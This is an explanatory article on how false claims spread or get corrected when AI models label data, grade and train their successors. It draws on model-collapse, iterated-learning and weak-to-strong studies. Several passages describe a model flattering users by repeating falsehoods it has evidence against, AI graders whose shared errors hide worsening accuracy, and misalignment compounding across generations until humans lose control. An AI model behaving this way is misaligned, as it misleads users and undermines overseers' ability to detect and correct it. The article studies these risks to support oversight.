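# Whether falsehoods compound or self-correct when AI models supervise their successors

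## How one AI model's mistakes can reach the next

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their behavior from training data. A model first learns to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust it with example answers and with judgments about which of its own answers are better. People wrote nearly all of this material for the early models, but models now supply much of it by writing example answers and ranking other models' answers. Models also pick documents for the training set and write the software that runs the training. A model that does any of this work is a supervisor, and the later model it shapes is its successor. Successors become supervisors in turn, which produces a sequence of generations.

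Some of the false claims that AI supervisors make reach their successors. This can happen because models help build the models that follow them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope and two colleagues described the worry that if one AI shapes the training of a second, and the second that of a third, the process could amplify the first model's faults while people understand the later models less and less.

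### The routes from supervisor to successor

The best-known route is through preference labels. A labeler sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training pushes the model toward answers like the preferred ones. The first labelers were people. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced Constitutional AI, which had a model judge which answers are harmful. In its first phase, the model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Training on such labels, at Anthropic and elsewhere, is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

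Much of the human contribution is then in the document of principles, but models contribute to that too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among the contributors to the current version. Anthropic uses the document directly in training to produce synthetic data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

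Labels cover only a tiny part of what a successor might write. Many developers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the successor to write answers that score highly. The reward model extends the labeler's judgments, including the mistaken ones, to questions the labeler never saw.

Distillation is more direct, because the successor learns to imitate the supervisor's output. Developers can train it on the supervisor's probabilities for each next word or only on the finished text. This choice affects how falsehoods spread, because probabilities can convey the supervisor's uncertainty, say 60% for one answer and 40% for another, whereas a single finished text gives one answer. Synthetic text works the same way on a larger scale, with models writing exercises, explanations and instructions for other models to learn from. Some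 transfer is unplanned. Pope thought the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 probably contained text by its predecessor, GPT-3, because so many people were using GPT-3.

A supervisor can also shape a successor by filtering its training data. Pope imagines a model with a slight bias against some demographic group that is asked to delete texts it judges "factually implausible". It deletes a few too many favorable texts about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The next model learns from what remains, becomes more biased, and filters more harshly. Pope extends the argument to any mildly held preference or factual belief. This thought experiment shows that such a loop is possible, but not how often one occurs.

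A model's mistakes can also reach its successor through evaluation, even if the training data contains no false sentences. Suppose a model grades several candidate successors and developers keep the one with the highest grade. If the grader has the wrong answer to a question, a candidate that answers correctly loses a mark. Human-made tests have this defect too. In Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark note that scores on standard tests often level off below 100% because the question and answer sets contain errors.

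Finally, mistakes can spread through research code. Pope and his colleagues tentatively ranked changes to algorithms as less dangerous than changes to data, since a new architecture or optimizer seldom favors one set of values over another. That seems right for optimizers, but it does not cover the scripts that select documents, match answers to an answer key or compute a grade. A single bug in one of these scripts can corrupt thousands of labels even if no model has asserted anything false.

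### One false claim, followed through the labels

Old window panes are uneven because of the way glassmakers made them. Many people have heard that the panes are thicker at the bottom because glass is a liquid that flows slowly downward, but glass at room temperature does not flow measurably even over centuries. Suppose a supervising model learned the false explanation from its training text.

Developers ask the model in training why old window panes are thicker at the bottom, and sample two answers. Answer A gives the story that the glass flowed downward over time, and answer B describes how glassmakers worked. The supervisor faithfully follows its instruction to choose the more accurate answer, and chooses A. The dataset now records that A beat B, usually without a reason.

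Next, developers fit a reward model to this record and many others. A standard formula converts the difference d between two answers' scores into the probability that the supervisor will choose the higher-scoring answer: P = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the supervisor chose the flowing-glass answer in nine of every ten such comparisons, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 points.

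Suppose the successor learned from better text than its supervisor did and starts out more accurate on this question, giving the correct explanation 70% of the time. Training rewards higher scores and, in a common version, penalizes the successor for moving far from its starting behavior. If the penalty has unit strength and training works ideally, the odds of the flowing-glass answer are multiplied by e^d, which is 9. The odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, so the successor goes from giving the false answer 30% of the time to giving it 79% of the time.

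When developers make the successor a labeler, the cycle repeats. By then the error has gone from a sentence in a document to a mark beside answer A, then to a difference in scores, and finally to a tendency in the new model. An auditor who reads the labels sees nothing wrong, because each one correctly records what the supervisor preferred. People can find the mistake only by comparing the claim with facts about glass or with the judgments of a labeler that doesn't share the misconception.

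### Three kinds of falsehood

In the glass example so far, the supervisor is making an honest mistake. It learned something false, and nothing else in the model contradicts that falsehood, so the supervisor gives the same answer even when the question is rephrased ten times.

The same model may also state a guess as fact. Asked what year a glazier fitted the windows of some small parish church, it may assign a 20% probability to 1687 and spread the rest over dozens of other years, yet write "1687" without qualification. Repeating the question makes the uncertainty fairly easy to detect, because the model gives different years, but a single answer doesn't show it.

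A model can also repeat false claims that it has internal evidence against. For example, it might correctly say that the glass in window panes doesn't flow when a stranger asks, but agree that it does when a user writes that his grandfather, a lifelong glazier, swore to it. Training that rewarded pleasing answers can produce this behavior.

A bare preference label records only that one answer won, not whether the labeler had learned an error, had guessed, or had favored an answer it had internal evidence against. One kind of falsehood can therefore become another in the successor. A successor that trains on "1687" in confident prose may learn the year as a fact, and a claim that its supervisor had internal evidence against can become the successor's honest mistake. The error is then harder to find, because asking again or comparing the model's output with its internal state worked on the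 supervisor but may reveal nothing in the successor. This change is not inevitable, because a successor whose pretraining text included the right explanation may keep some trace of the conflict.

### Compounding, entrenchment and self-correction

Falsehoods compound when the share of false claims grows from one generation to the next. They self-correct when that share falls without people removing each error. A falsehood is entrenched when it survives every generation because nothing in the process can detect it. All three can happen to different claims in the same sequence of models, and an average error rate does not distinguish them.

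The figures below are invented. They track 1,000 claims through four generations of models. In each generation, the number of careless slips falls by 60%, the number of shared misconceptions stays the same, and the number of claims that please the user grows by half.

| Generation | Slips | Shared misconceptions | Pleasing falsehoods | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 30 | 20 | 20.0% |
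| 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 45 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 68 | 10.8% |

The pleasing falsehoods compound throughout, but the average doesn't show this until the slips are nearly gone. For two generations the average falls by half, and anyone watching it would conclude that the models were correcting themselves.

Something similar can happen within a single answer. In an example from Pope, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made a model's final answers more accurate, while the written reasoning behind them contained more mistakes. A developer who checked only the final answers would have recorded an improvement and missed the mistakes in the reasoning.

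The grader that measures these errors may also be a model. If it shared the misconceptions and favored the pleasing falsehoods, it would count both as correct. The measured error rates for the four generations in the table would then be 15%, 6%, 2.4% and 1%, which would look like steady self-correction.

### How far AI supervision has gone

Anthropic has published more than most companies about its use of models to build models. According to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude also reviews proposed changes for defects before they merge. Anthropic also looked back at earlier incidents on claude.ai and estimated that, if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have detected about one in three of the bugs that caused them. This is evidence that models can remove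 errors, but those bugs came from human engineers. The analysis therefore doesn't show how well Claude catches the mistakes that Claude tends to make, which matters more when the same family of models both writes and reviews the code.

Models grade much of this work as well. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour and asked a separate Claude whether a model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. This judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's step 64% of the time. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic added 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' steps in only about 20% of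 them. It is therefore unlikely that the judge favors AI suggestions regardless of quality, but the check could still miss a misconception that the judge shares with the model it is judging.

People still chose the goals. Anthropic found large gaps between Claude and skilled staff in deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. More recent figures suggest that people have moved further from the details. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The figure is for August, up from zero in February. By then, about 30,000 agents, copies of the model that carry out tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering at the company. Anthropic compiled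 these numbers itself and published them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with a plan to let outside evaluators verify such metrics.

METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning. In *AI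 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that doubling overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers' labor by perhaps ten times, a figure she calls very uncertain. If she is even roughly right, each hour of human attention now has to cover far more work than it did a year ago.

A person can direct an AI model's work and still leave the judgment calls to the model. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the trial measured deference rather than acceptance of false claims. Still, an analyst who defers that often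 would not reliably catch a supervising model's errors.

Favaro and Clark describe two possible outcomes if models built their successors without people. The models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed, or to halt development if they could not. Alternatively, the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behavior at odds with what their developers intend, could compound over the generations, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes from this uncertainty that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Favaro and Clark also acknowledge that developers may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to know "which trendline we are actually on",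 a problem that applies to falsehoods as much as to misalignment.

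## How error rates change over generations

Two rates determine whether the share of false claims rises or falls from one generation to the next. The correction rate, c, is the share of inherited errors that a generation removes. The introduction rate, n, is the share of previously correct claims that it turns false. If a fraction e of one model's claims are false, the fraction for its successor is

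e′ = (1 − c)e + n(1 − e)

A successor's errors are the inherited ones that survive plus the new ones it introduces. Suppose a supervisor gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and its successor corrects half of those errors but gets wrong 2% of the claims the supervisor got right. Fifty old errors survive and 18 new ones appear, so the successor gets 68 wrong. At the same rates, the next model gets about 53 wrong and the one after that about 45.

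The improvement slows because each generation has fewer errors to correct but about as many correct claims to spoil. It stops when corrections and new errors balance, at a resting point of

e* = n/(n + c)

If each generation makes 2% of correct claims false (n) and corrects 50% of false ones (c), the error rate settles at 3.8%. With n still at 2% but c at only 5%, it settles at 28.6%.

The starting error rate doesn't change the resting point, but it determines whether errors rise or fall toward it. In each generation, the distance to the resting point shrinks to (1 − c − n) of its previous value, which is 48% in the first case and 93% in the second. In the second case, where 5% of errors are corrected per generation and the resting point is 28.6%, a sequence that starts with 10% errors reaches 19.6% after ten generations. A sequence that starts at 40% falls toward 28.6%. The same values of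 c and n can therefore make errors compound or self-correct, depending on the starting rate.

Errors don't have to grow without limit just because every generation adds some. If the correction rate is constant and above zero, the error rate settles below 100%. That level can still be high, and it depends only on the ratio of the rate of new errors (n) to the correction rate (c). A developer might halve n by making each model copy its predecessor more faithfully, but if this also halves c, the long-run error rate stays the same.

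### Runaway growth

With constant rates, errors always level off. They grow out of control only if the rates change as errors accumulate. The correction rate c might fall because the models checking for mistakes have increasingly learned the same mistakes. Suppose c is 50% when there are no errors and drops by two percentage points for every point of error, reaching zero at an error rate of 25%, while n stays at 2%. The error rate then has two balance points, 4.7% and 21.3%. If it starts below 21.3%, it settles at 4.7%. If it starts at 23%, it rises to 23.6%, 24.5% and 25.8% over the next three generations. After that, no errors are corrected, and each generation turns another 2% of the remaining true claims false.

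The introduction rate might also rise with the error rate, because a model that accepts one false claim may infer others from it. If n is proportional to the existing error rate, n = ke, errors spread like an epidemic. While errors are rare, they multiply by about 1 + k − c in each generation. With k = 30% and c = 20%, they grow by about 10% per generation at first and level off at 1 − c/k, or one third of all claims. If c is larger than k, errors die out whatever their initial number. Such growth seems most plausible in research, where many conclusions can depend on one premise, and least plausible for isolated facts such as the date of a church window.

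### Visible and undetectable errors

The correction rate also differs between kinds of error. Suppose 9% of the first model's claims contain errors that later models can usually detect, and 1% contain errors that they cannot detect, most often because they share the misconception. Suppose also that c = 80% and n = 1% for detectable errors, while c = 0 and n = 0.5% for undetectable ones. The recurrence applies to each kind separately, and the table gives the results as percentages of all claims.

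| Generation | Visible errors | Undetectable errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The total error rate falls by almost two thirds in two generations and then rises again, even though the underlying rates stay constant. Each generation adds half a percentage point of undetectable errors, and the decline in visible errors no longer offsets this once they approach 1.2%, where they level off. By generation ten the total is 7.1%, of which 5.8 points are undetectable errors. In generation 17 it passes its starting level of 10%.

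Correcting more of the visible errors would help little. Raising their correction rate from 80% to 95% would lower their long-run level from 1.2% to 1.0%. A new check that corrected just 10% of the currently undetectable errors in each generation would keep their rate from ever exceeding 4.8%.

### Copying without checking

In the simplest process, each model trains on text that its predecessor wrote and nobody corrected. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) made this process widely known. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the result. They repeated the cycle for nine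 generations and ran the experiment five times.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original data, but only slightly when each generation kept a random 10% of it. The paper calls this effect model collapse. Early on, a model loses rare content, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original text.

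Much of the loss comes from sampling. Suppose a fact makes up one in every 10,000 statements, and a model writes 10,000 statements for its successor. Even a perfect model has about a 37% chance of leaving the fact out, (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000. Once a generation has omitted the fact, no later model in a closed chain can learn it. In the idealized case that Shumailov and colleagues analyze, the losses continue until only one item remains, and each item's chance of being the last one equals its original frequency.

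Under sampling alone, a claim's chance of taking over equals its share of the original statements about a topic, whether it is true or false. If 1% of those statements are false, the falsehood has a 1% chance of taking over and a 99% chance of vanishing. If 90% are false, the falsehood will probably take over. Sampling therefore tends to remove rare claims, both true and false, but doesn't change the expected share of false claims. Any systematic growth in falsehoods must have other causes.

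Perplexity is also a poor measure of truth. Shumailov and colleagues give sample continuations of a passage about medieval church towers. The Generation 0 output mentions an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century", a contradiction that appeared before any model had trained on another's output. The Generation 9 output lists black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. The Generation 9 text is much worse, but the error about the church is more likely to mislead a reader.

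### Adding real data

In practice, developers rarely throw their old data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and tested adding each new batch of synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing that data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) recounts their finding that the expected test error then stays bounded however many generations follow. The theory covers simple statistical models, and experiments with language models and image generators agreed with it.

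As synthetic data accumulate, they make up a growing share of the training set, and the final model does worse than one trained on the real data alone. He and colleagues point out that all the synthetic text derives from one batch of real data, so it cannot contain more information than that batch. They find that when new real data arrive in every round instead, synthetic data can improve the model if developers limit their weight. When the real and synthetic datasets are the same size, the best weight for the real data is about 62%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

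Given enough rounds of fresh, accurate data, the models can even converge on the truth. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove this in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* for models that train on all earlier data plus new real and synthetic samples. After t generations, the distance between the model and the real distribution is at most proportional to t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. Here α is the real share of each new batch, and p measures how quickly the method learns from clean data. This bound can shrink very slowly. If α is 10% and p is larger, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many generations.

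The theorem also implies that if the real data always come from the same biased source, the models converge to that source's bias. This corollary matters more for falsehoods. For example, if most new web pages about old windows repeat the false story that glass flows, training on more of those pages will not remove it from the models.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, find a pattern much like the recurrence. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When each generation's errors are small, the weight of an error from m generations ago is proportional to (1 − α)^(2m), where α is the fraction of fresh data. After ten generations, an error keeps about 12% of its original weight with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. The total error cannot reach zero while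 every generation makes new errors.

The supply of real data also has to last. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data must eventually fail. The recurrence gives a similar result, because as the correction rate c falls to zero, the resting point n/(n + c) rises toward 100%.

Using AI models could reduce the supply of independently researched training data. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Nam Le (2026) analyzes what happens when people can either research a fact at some cost or ask a model for almost nothing, and what they write becomes training data for the next model. If research costs 30% of what a right answer is worth, the model's accuracy settles at 70%. Above that level, more people ask the model and fewer do research, so the training data get worse. Below it, research becomes worthwhile again.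 Le derived this result mathematically and checked it by simulation but did not test it on real users. If it holds, widespread use of a model lowers the correction rate for its successors.

### How fast collapse happens

Collapse can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) concludes that forgetting simple distributions takes a long time when there are many samples. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a 50-generation test in which every generation started from the same base model and trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text. The spread of the outputs, measured in a space that represents sentence meanings, shrank mildly but steadily. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, describes the evidence on the severity of collapse as fragmented because experiments use different measures and tools.

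Le trained simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and measured how many rare words survived. After 12 generations of training only on the previous model's output, the training text contained 20% as many rare words as at the start. With 10% fresh text in each generation the figure was 49%, and with 30% it was 75%. When Le kept all the earlier data, no rare words disappeared. A calculation that assumed only random sampling predicted these declines to within three percentage points.

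After ten generations without fresh text, OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words, more than the 33% predicted from sampling alone. Each generation in this experiment started from the original pretrained model, so pretraining probably kept resupplying words that the synthetic text had lost.

Keeping only the most plausible text made the loss of rare words much worse. When Le had OPT-125m generate twice as much text as needed and kept the half that the model rated most likely, only 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Developers who use a model to filter synthetic text for naturalness may therefore be speeding up the loss.

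### Lost facts and false claims

Le's equation for facts separates those that a sequence of models loses from those that become false. Let q be the share of facts that a model holds correctly. Fresh data supply a fact with probability φ. If they don't, the fact survives only if the previous model held it, copying preserves it (probability σ) and it is still true (probability 1 − u). This gives

q′ = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

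With invented values of 40% for φ, 90% for σ and 10% for u, the sequence settles at about 78% correct facts. Le's companion equation gives about 9% outdated facts, for which the model's value used to be true. The remaining 13% are missing.

Le tested the equation by training OPT-125m on text about where 2,000 fictional people lived, each in one of 50 cities. In each generation, 30% of the text was fresh and the previous model wrote the rest. When nobody moved, models that restarted from pretrained weights named the right city for 19% of people in the later generations, compared with 55% for models that saw only fresh text. When 40% of people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 12% and the models gave an outdated city for 8%. Le estimated φ and σ from the runs where nobody moved and used them to predict accuracy in the runs where people did. For people mentioned moderately often in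 the text, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average.

Models that continued from their predecessor's weights were correct more often but also kept more old errors. When no one moved, they gave the correct city for 65% of people, because each generation added to what it already knew. When 40% of people moved, they gave the correct city for 28% and an outdated one for 21%.

A lost fact can also lead to a false claim. Le's test takes the most probable of the 50 cities as the model's answer, so a model that has forgotten where someone lives still gives a city, usually a wrong one. A successor may then learn that guess as fact, as with the date of the church windows.

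### Fluent text with false answers

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tracked a model's factual answers through repeated training. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text in which the previous generation had written 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages. After each round they tested the model on five subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, with 100 questions per subject.

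The researchers describe three stages. At first the model stays accurate. Then its accuracy falls while its answers remain well-formed and confident. In the last stage it stops following instructions, its answers are little better than chance, and its text turns into gibberish. The confidently wrong stage began only in later generations with 25% synthetic text, and about midway with 50%. With 100%, the model passed through that stage early and went on to gibberish.

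One question about a passage on Hernán Cortés asked why the Spanish came to the Americas. In the half-synthetic run, the original model gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with probability 0.999. By generation 4, the model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with probability 0.928, and it still chose that answer at generation 12. With 25% synthetic text, the model was right at generation 4 but wrong by generation 6, when its explanation for the wrong answer included "The text explicitly states...".

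Answers sometimes changed from wrong to right. The original model answered a question on ancient Indian religion incorrectly, but after one round both the 25% and the 50% runs answered it correctly. The 25% run was still right at generation 6 but wrong again by generation 11. A few sample questions are therefore weak evidence of the overall trend.

The experiment shows that false answers can become more common while models stay fluent, but it doesn't show a particular falsehood passing from one model to another. The training text was general encyclopedia prose, so it probably didn't contain these wrong answers. Repeated training more likely damaged the models' existing knowledge. When Keisha and colleagues trained only on passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points with general text. They tested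 one small model, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

In a second experiment, a model's knowledge also declined while its measured fluency improved. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on professional biographies that it had written itself. In the first version, the model completed the openings of real biographies, and its MMLU score fell from 42% to 32% over five rounds. In the second, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, and the score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Perplexity, the fluency measure, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first version, but this is misleading because the researchers computed it on each round's own training text, which had become easier to predict. Most measures of gender bias also worsened, though one had nearly returned to its starting value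 by the fifth round of the second version.

Synthetic text doesn't always cause such damage. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy in a small training check, but its synthetic text came from a single generation.

### Where a closed chain of learners ends

The end state of a chain of copies depends on what the learners are inclined to believe. In 2007, the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a theorem about this for iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. Every learner starts with a prior, p(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence. It observes data d from its predecessor and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, p(h|d). It then samples a hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

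The theorem applies when all learners share the same prior and the data never completely rule out a hypothesis. The probability that a learner far enough down the chain holds hypothesis h is then its prior probability, p(h), whatever the first learner believed.

The proof starts by supposing that one learner's hypothesis follows the prior. The data that learner produces then have the distribution p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summed over the hypotheses, which matches the next learner's prediction. Averaging the next learner's posterior over these data gives Σ p(h|d)p(d) = p(h), so that learner's hypothesis also follows the prior. By a standard result for processes in which each step depends only on the last, the chain approaches the prior from any starting point.

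Suppose every learner starts with a 70% prior probability for the false story that old window glass flows, then hears one statement that matches its predecessor's belief 80% of the time. If the first learner knows the truth, the second has a 52% chance of believing it, the third 37%, and the fourth 32%. The chance soon levels off at about 30%, the prior probability of the truth.

In the recurrence, c is the 20% chance that a learner rejects the story when its predecessor accepted it, and n is the 48% chance that a learner accepts the story when its predecessor rejected it. The probability that a learner accepts the story therefore approaches n/(n + c), or 70%. If each statement matched the predecessor's belief 99% of the time, c would be about 1.4% and n about 3.3%. The chain would then need more than 14 generations to get halfway to the same 70%.

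Language models are not exact Bayesian learners, but models that share pretraining text and architecture also share biases. Le's result with OPT-125m loosely fits the theorem, since the pretrained weights kept moving each generation back toward what the original model had learned. Early errors disappear over generations if the shared bias is toward the truth, but if it is toward a popular misconception, an accurate first supervisor only delays the errors.

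The end state also depends on how learners choose between beliefs. Developers often train on a model's most likely answer instead of a random sample of its answers. Suppose that each learner in the glass example adopts whichever belief is more probable, and that the prior for the flowing-glass story is 85%. A learner who hears the truth still gives the story a probability of 59%, so every learner adopts it, although the prior left a 15% chance that it was false.

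The theorem would not apply if each generation received outside evidence, because the chain would then no longer depend on the prior alone. It also would not apply if a successor had better pretraining than its supervisor, because the two would have different priors and the theorem assumes a shared one.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Several generations of models have learned the term "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. According to Gizmodo, the term began as a scanning mistake, when software digitizing two 1950s papers from *Bacteriological Reviews* joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. It appeared again decades later in papers from Iran, probably through a translation error, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

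In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced a nonsense phrase through language models by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers call such an error a "digital fossil" and consider it nearly impossible to remove.

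The phrase also spread in the scientific literature. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reported in February 2025 that a search found it in nearly two dozen articles. One 2024 paper's senior author was an editor at the publisher Elsevier, which said it was "content" with the wording. According to ZME Science, journals have corrected or retracted some of the papers, and the newspaper El País quoted the phrase in 2023.

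The phrase may have persisted for a simpler reason than one model passing it to the next. The faulty scans remained online, so each generation could have learned it from the same source. Some authors may have copied it from other papers, and Retraction Watch treats it as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Models probably added some of the later uses, and those uses may have reached newer training sets, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the original scans. In either case, retraining alone did not remove the phrase.

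The case also shows a weakness of accumulating data. Keeping the original text protects rare facts from collapse, but it also preserves rare errors. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every document that contains the phrase would also delete articles explaining that it is nonsense. Those articles could help newer models reject it. The published tests appear to stop at models released in 2024, so it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still produce the phrase.

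In August, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reported a newer case, in which invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen were turning up in the academic record. These names will be harder to remove than a nonsense phrase because a search for them also finds real people.

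## The case that stronger successors correct their predecessors

Most of the models in the experiments above were no more capable than their predecessors, so they had little chance of noticing a mistake. Real successors are usually more capable than their supervisors, because developers make them larger or train them on more and better text. The optimistic argument is that such a successor uses its supervisor's labels to work out what the task is, then relies on its own better knowledge to do it. In the recurrence, the correction rate c would then be high and the introduction rate n would be low.

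The argument rests on three premises: that the successor represents the subject better than its supervisor does, that it cannot easily reproduce the supervisor's errors, and that training stops before it learns those errors.

These premises matter because a successor could learn either of two things from the same labels. Suppose a supervisor labels statements about old buildings as true or false and gets 80% of them right. The successor could learn to judge whether a statement is true, which would match 80% of the labels, or to predict whether the supervisor would call it true, which would match all of them. Pretraining may make the first easier to learn, but training on more labels increasingly rewards the second.

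### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone, a method called weak-to-strong training. They also trained a copy of the student on correct labels to find out what it could have achieved.

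Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Results were worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would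 prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three kinds of task, this one is closest to the preference labeling that supervisors use to shape their successors.

Students with the same PGR can correct different shares of their teachers' errors. Suppose a teacher is right on 80% of questions, the ceiling is 95% and the PGR is 0.5, so the student is right on 87.5%. The student might have corrected half of the teacher's errors and got about 3% of the teacher's correct answers wrong, or corrected three quarters of the errors and got about 9% of the correct answers wrong. The PGR also doesn't count any falsehood that the student would still hold after training on correct labels, because that falsehood lowers the ceiling too.

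Burns and colleagues also tried a short chain of generations. A small model labeled data for a slightly larger one, which labeled data for a still larger one, with two intermediate models before the final student. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off. The gains were small on the language tasks and absent on the preference task. The chess result is evidence for self-correction over several generations, but average accuracy doesn't show whether some of the first teacher's mistakes survived every step.

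### What the student already represents

There is good evidence that large pretrained models represent many subjects better than small ones. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read correct answers from a student's internal activations. On average, it was right 72% of the time before the student had any further training and 78% after the student trained on its teacher's flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. Training on the flawed labels therefore made correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, although a model's outputs may not match what it represents.

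One objection is that the student may have already seen the answers in its pretraining text, which was full of people discussing science and expressing opinions. The labels may only have prompted it to recall them. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it could make their results too optimistic. They partly addressed it by testing image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. An older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labeled pictures for two of these models. The better student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.4.

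Leakage can help correct inherited falsehoods. A successor that has read a correct account of how glassmakers made window panes has a source of truth that its supervisor did not provide. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a mathematical version of this case, in which a task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part, while the student learned the hard part in pretraining. The student learns the easy part from the teacher's labels, retains the hard part, and outperforms the teacher.

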